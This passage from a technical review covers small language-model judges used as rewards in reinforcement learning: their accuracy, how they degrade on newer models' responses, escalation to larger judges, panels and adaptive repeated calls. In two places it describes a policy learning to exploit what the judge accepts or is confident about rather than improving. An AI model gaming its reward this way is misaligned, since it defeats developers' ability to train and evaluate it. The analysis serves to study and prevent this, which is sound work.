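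The prompted 1.7-billion-parameter judge was barely more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing, yet the policy trained with it improved by 3.6 points. This is consistent with Rad and colleagues' equation, which only requires a judge to accept correct responses more often than incorrect ones. But the scores are averages over many sampled answers, so some of the gain may come from the policy concentrating on answers it already favoured, as in Wang's experiments.

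Showing the small judge a reference answer worked far better than training it. The judge's accuracy rose by 14 points to 70.6%, matching that of the prompted 32-billion-parameter judge, which had no reference. The policy's accuracy reached 40.7%.

This helps explain why a model of the same size did so well as a probe in the study by Xie and colleagues. Their rubrics listed what a good answer should contain, so the judge had to recognise those things in the response, whereas the judge in *RLLM* had to work out whether a solution to a competition problem was right. Training can improve how a small judge reports what it recognises, but it's much harder to teach a model with 1.7 billion parameters to solve problems beyond its ability.

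### Responses from newer models

A judge trained on the responses available at the time may be less accurate on responses from later models. To measure this, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained two judges with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion. The judges compared a correct and an incorrect solution to the same olympiad-style mathematics problem, both written by the same model. The labels came from checkable answers.

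Singh and colleagues divided the models that wrote the solutions into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a mostly newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. In all nine combinations of judge and training method, judges trained on the weaker group's solutions were less accurate on the stronger group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

Wrong solutions by strong models may be harder to detect, so part of the drop could occur with any judge. Retraining shows how much new data can fix: on the stronger group's solutions, judges trained on that group were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than judges trained on the weaker group. Judges lost less accuracy in the other direction. On the weaker group's solutions, judges trained on the stronger group ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on the weaker group. Training on the weaker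 group's solutions and then on the stronger group's gave a better balance than training on either group alone.

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter judge on responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama or Qwen3 model instead of responses from the policy. Both versions of the judge became more accurate on responses like those in their training data, but the policies trained with them scored 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly below the 41.9% for a policy trained with the untrained judge.

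Trained judges also have problems when the subject or task format changes. A probe that Xie and colleagues trained on science criteria scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. They also tested Rubric-RM, a pair of trained judges that use a rubric to compare two responses. With the new prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version returned a readable preference for only about 40% of pairs.

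The policy in a training run also changes in response to the judge's rewards. Singh and colleagues' newer models were never trained against the judges, so accuracy could well fall further during training than it did in their study.

### Escalation

Instead of making the small judge good enough for every case, a developer can let it decide the clear ones and pass uncertain ones to a larger judge. If a small-judge verdict costs 1 unit, a large-judge verdict costs 10.7 (the ratio of judging times above), and the small judge passes on a share q of cases, the cost per case is

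$$1+10.7\,q.$$

With q = 10%, this is 2.07 units, compared with 10.7 for sending everything to the large judge. In the run by Xie and colleagues, judging would have taken about 4.8 hours instead of 25.

How much sending cases to a larger judge improves accuracy depends on whether the small judge is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the small judge makes 160 errors in 1,000 verdicts and sends 100 of those cases to a larger judge, which is right on 90% of the cases it receives. Total errors would fall to about 154 if the 100 cases were chosen at random, and to about 70 if the small judge had been wrong on all of them.

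| Cases passed on | Small judge's errors among them | Total errors after escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly doubtful verdicts | 45 | 125 |
| A random sample | 16 | 154 |
| Mostly correct verdicts | 5 | 165 |

In the last row, escalation adds errors, because the larger judge gets 10 cases wrong and the small judge would have gotten only 5 wrong. Even in the first row, 115 of the remaining errors are confident mistakes by the small judge that were never sent to the larger one.

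To choose a fixed cut-off in advance, the developer also needs calibrated confidence, meaning that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If a judge reports 95% confidence in verdicts that are right only 70% of the time, a rule that escalates everything below 90% will send none of them to the larger judge. The two-constant formula from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* can correct this with at least a few hundred labels, but the correction may not hold on harder prompts, where that study's judge was too generous.

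Training makes confident errors more common because the policy learns whatever the judge accepts most readily. In the earlier example, the judge always accepts its favoured style, so responses in that style would never look uncertain. Similarly, the 8-billion-parameter probe gave all 32 sampled responses a reward above 0.95, so a confidence rule would probably have escalated almost none of them, even though GPT-4o's average score for that policy was 0.51.

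Sending a random extra 5% of cases to the larger judge would help detect this, at a cost of about 0.5 units per case. The random sample would also show how the small judge's agreement with the larger one changes during training. Human labels or checkable answers would still be needed to find errors that both judges make.

GRPO compares responses within a group, so sending only the uncertain ones to the larger judge can skew the comparison. If the larger judge is stricter, a response loses reward just because the small judge was uncertain about it. The policy would then learn to write responses that the small judge is certain about, whether or not they are better. Having the larger judge score the whole group avoids this but costs more. If 10% of responses are uncertain, independently of each other, about 34% of groups of four contain at least one, and the cost rises to 4.7 units per response.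 With groups of eight, the cost is 7.1 units per response.

None of the studies of trained judges above used escalation while training a policy, so its effect on the policy is still unmeasured.

### Panels and repeated calls

A panel of small judges could reduce errors if the judges made different mistakes. If three judges each had the example judge's true-positive rate of 0.9 and false-positive rate of 0.3, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would have rates of 0.97 and 0.22. Requiring all three to accept would give rates of 0.73 and 0.03.

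Real panels fall well short of this. Zhou's panel accepted about half of all wrong answers even though all three judges had to agree, and agreement between the two judges in *BAITBENCH* added little. Disagreement within a panel may still help choose which cases to send to a larger judge.

Repeated calls to the same judge reduce noise, and a developer can save calls by spending more of them on responses whose scores vary most. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, start by judging every response the same number of times. Each further call then goes to the response with the largest value of

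$$\frac{\bar V_i}{n_i},$$

where n_i is the number of calls so far and V̄_i is a cautious (high) estimate of the variance of its scores.

Suppose one response's scores have a variance of 0.01 and another's have a variance of 0.09. With ten calls each, the standard errors of the two averages are 0.03 and 0.09. With two calls for the first and 18 for the second, both are 0.07, so the larger error falls while the total stays at 20 calls. Equal allocation would take 36 calls to reduce the larger error to 0.07.

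Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 responses with two judges, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and GPT-4.1-nano, each rating four qualities such as helpfulness. With 50,000 calls, the largest error in any response's average score was 16% to 36% lower than when the calls were split equally. They say the method needs about half as many calls for the same error. 50,000 adaptive calls matched or beat 100,000 equally split calls in four of the eight settings and fell somewhat short in the other four.

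The test measured error as distance from the judge's own long-run average score, not from the true score, so better allocation of calls reduces noise but not bias. The test also used an average of 50 calls per response, about 20 of them to estimate the variances. Most training runs make one call per response or criterion, so they have no extra calls to reallocate.

Extra calls to the judge may improve a policy more if the judge uses them to compare responses. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on ordinary chat prompts, and the same model, given a judging prompt, served as the judge. GPT-4.1 then compared the policy's answers to Arena-Hard's hard prompts with those of a reference model. The policy's win rate was 5.3% when the judge had scored each response separately, 6.3% when it had compared each with one randomly chosen response, 8.5% when it had compared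 every pair, and 10.1% when it had compared every set of three. The margins of error are about one point, so the trend is fairly clear. On creative writing, the win rate rose from 12.4% to 14.7% when the judge had compared every pair but was 13.1% when it had compared sets of three, and these differences are within the margins of error.
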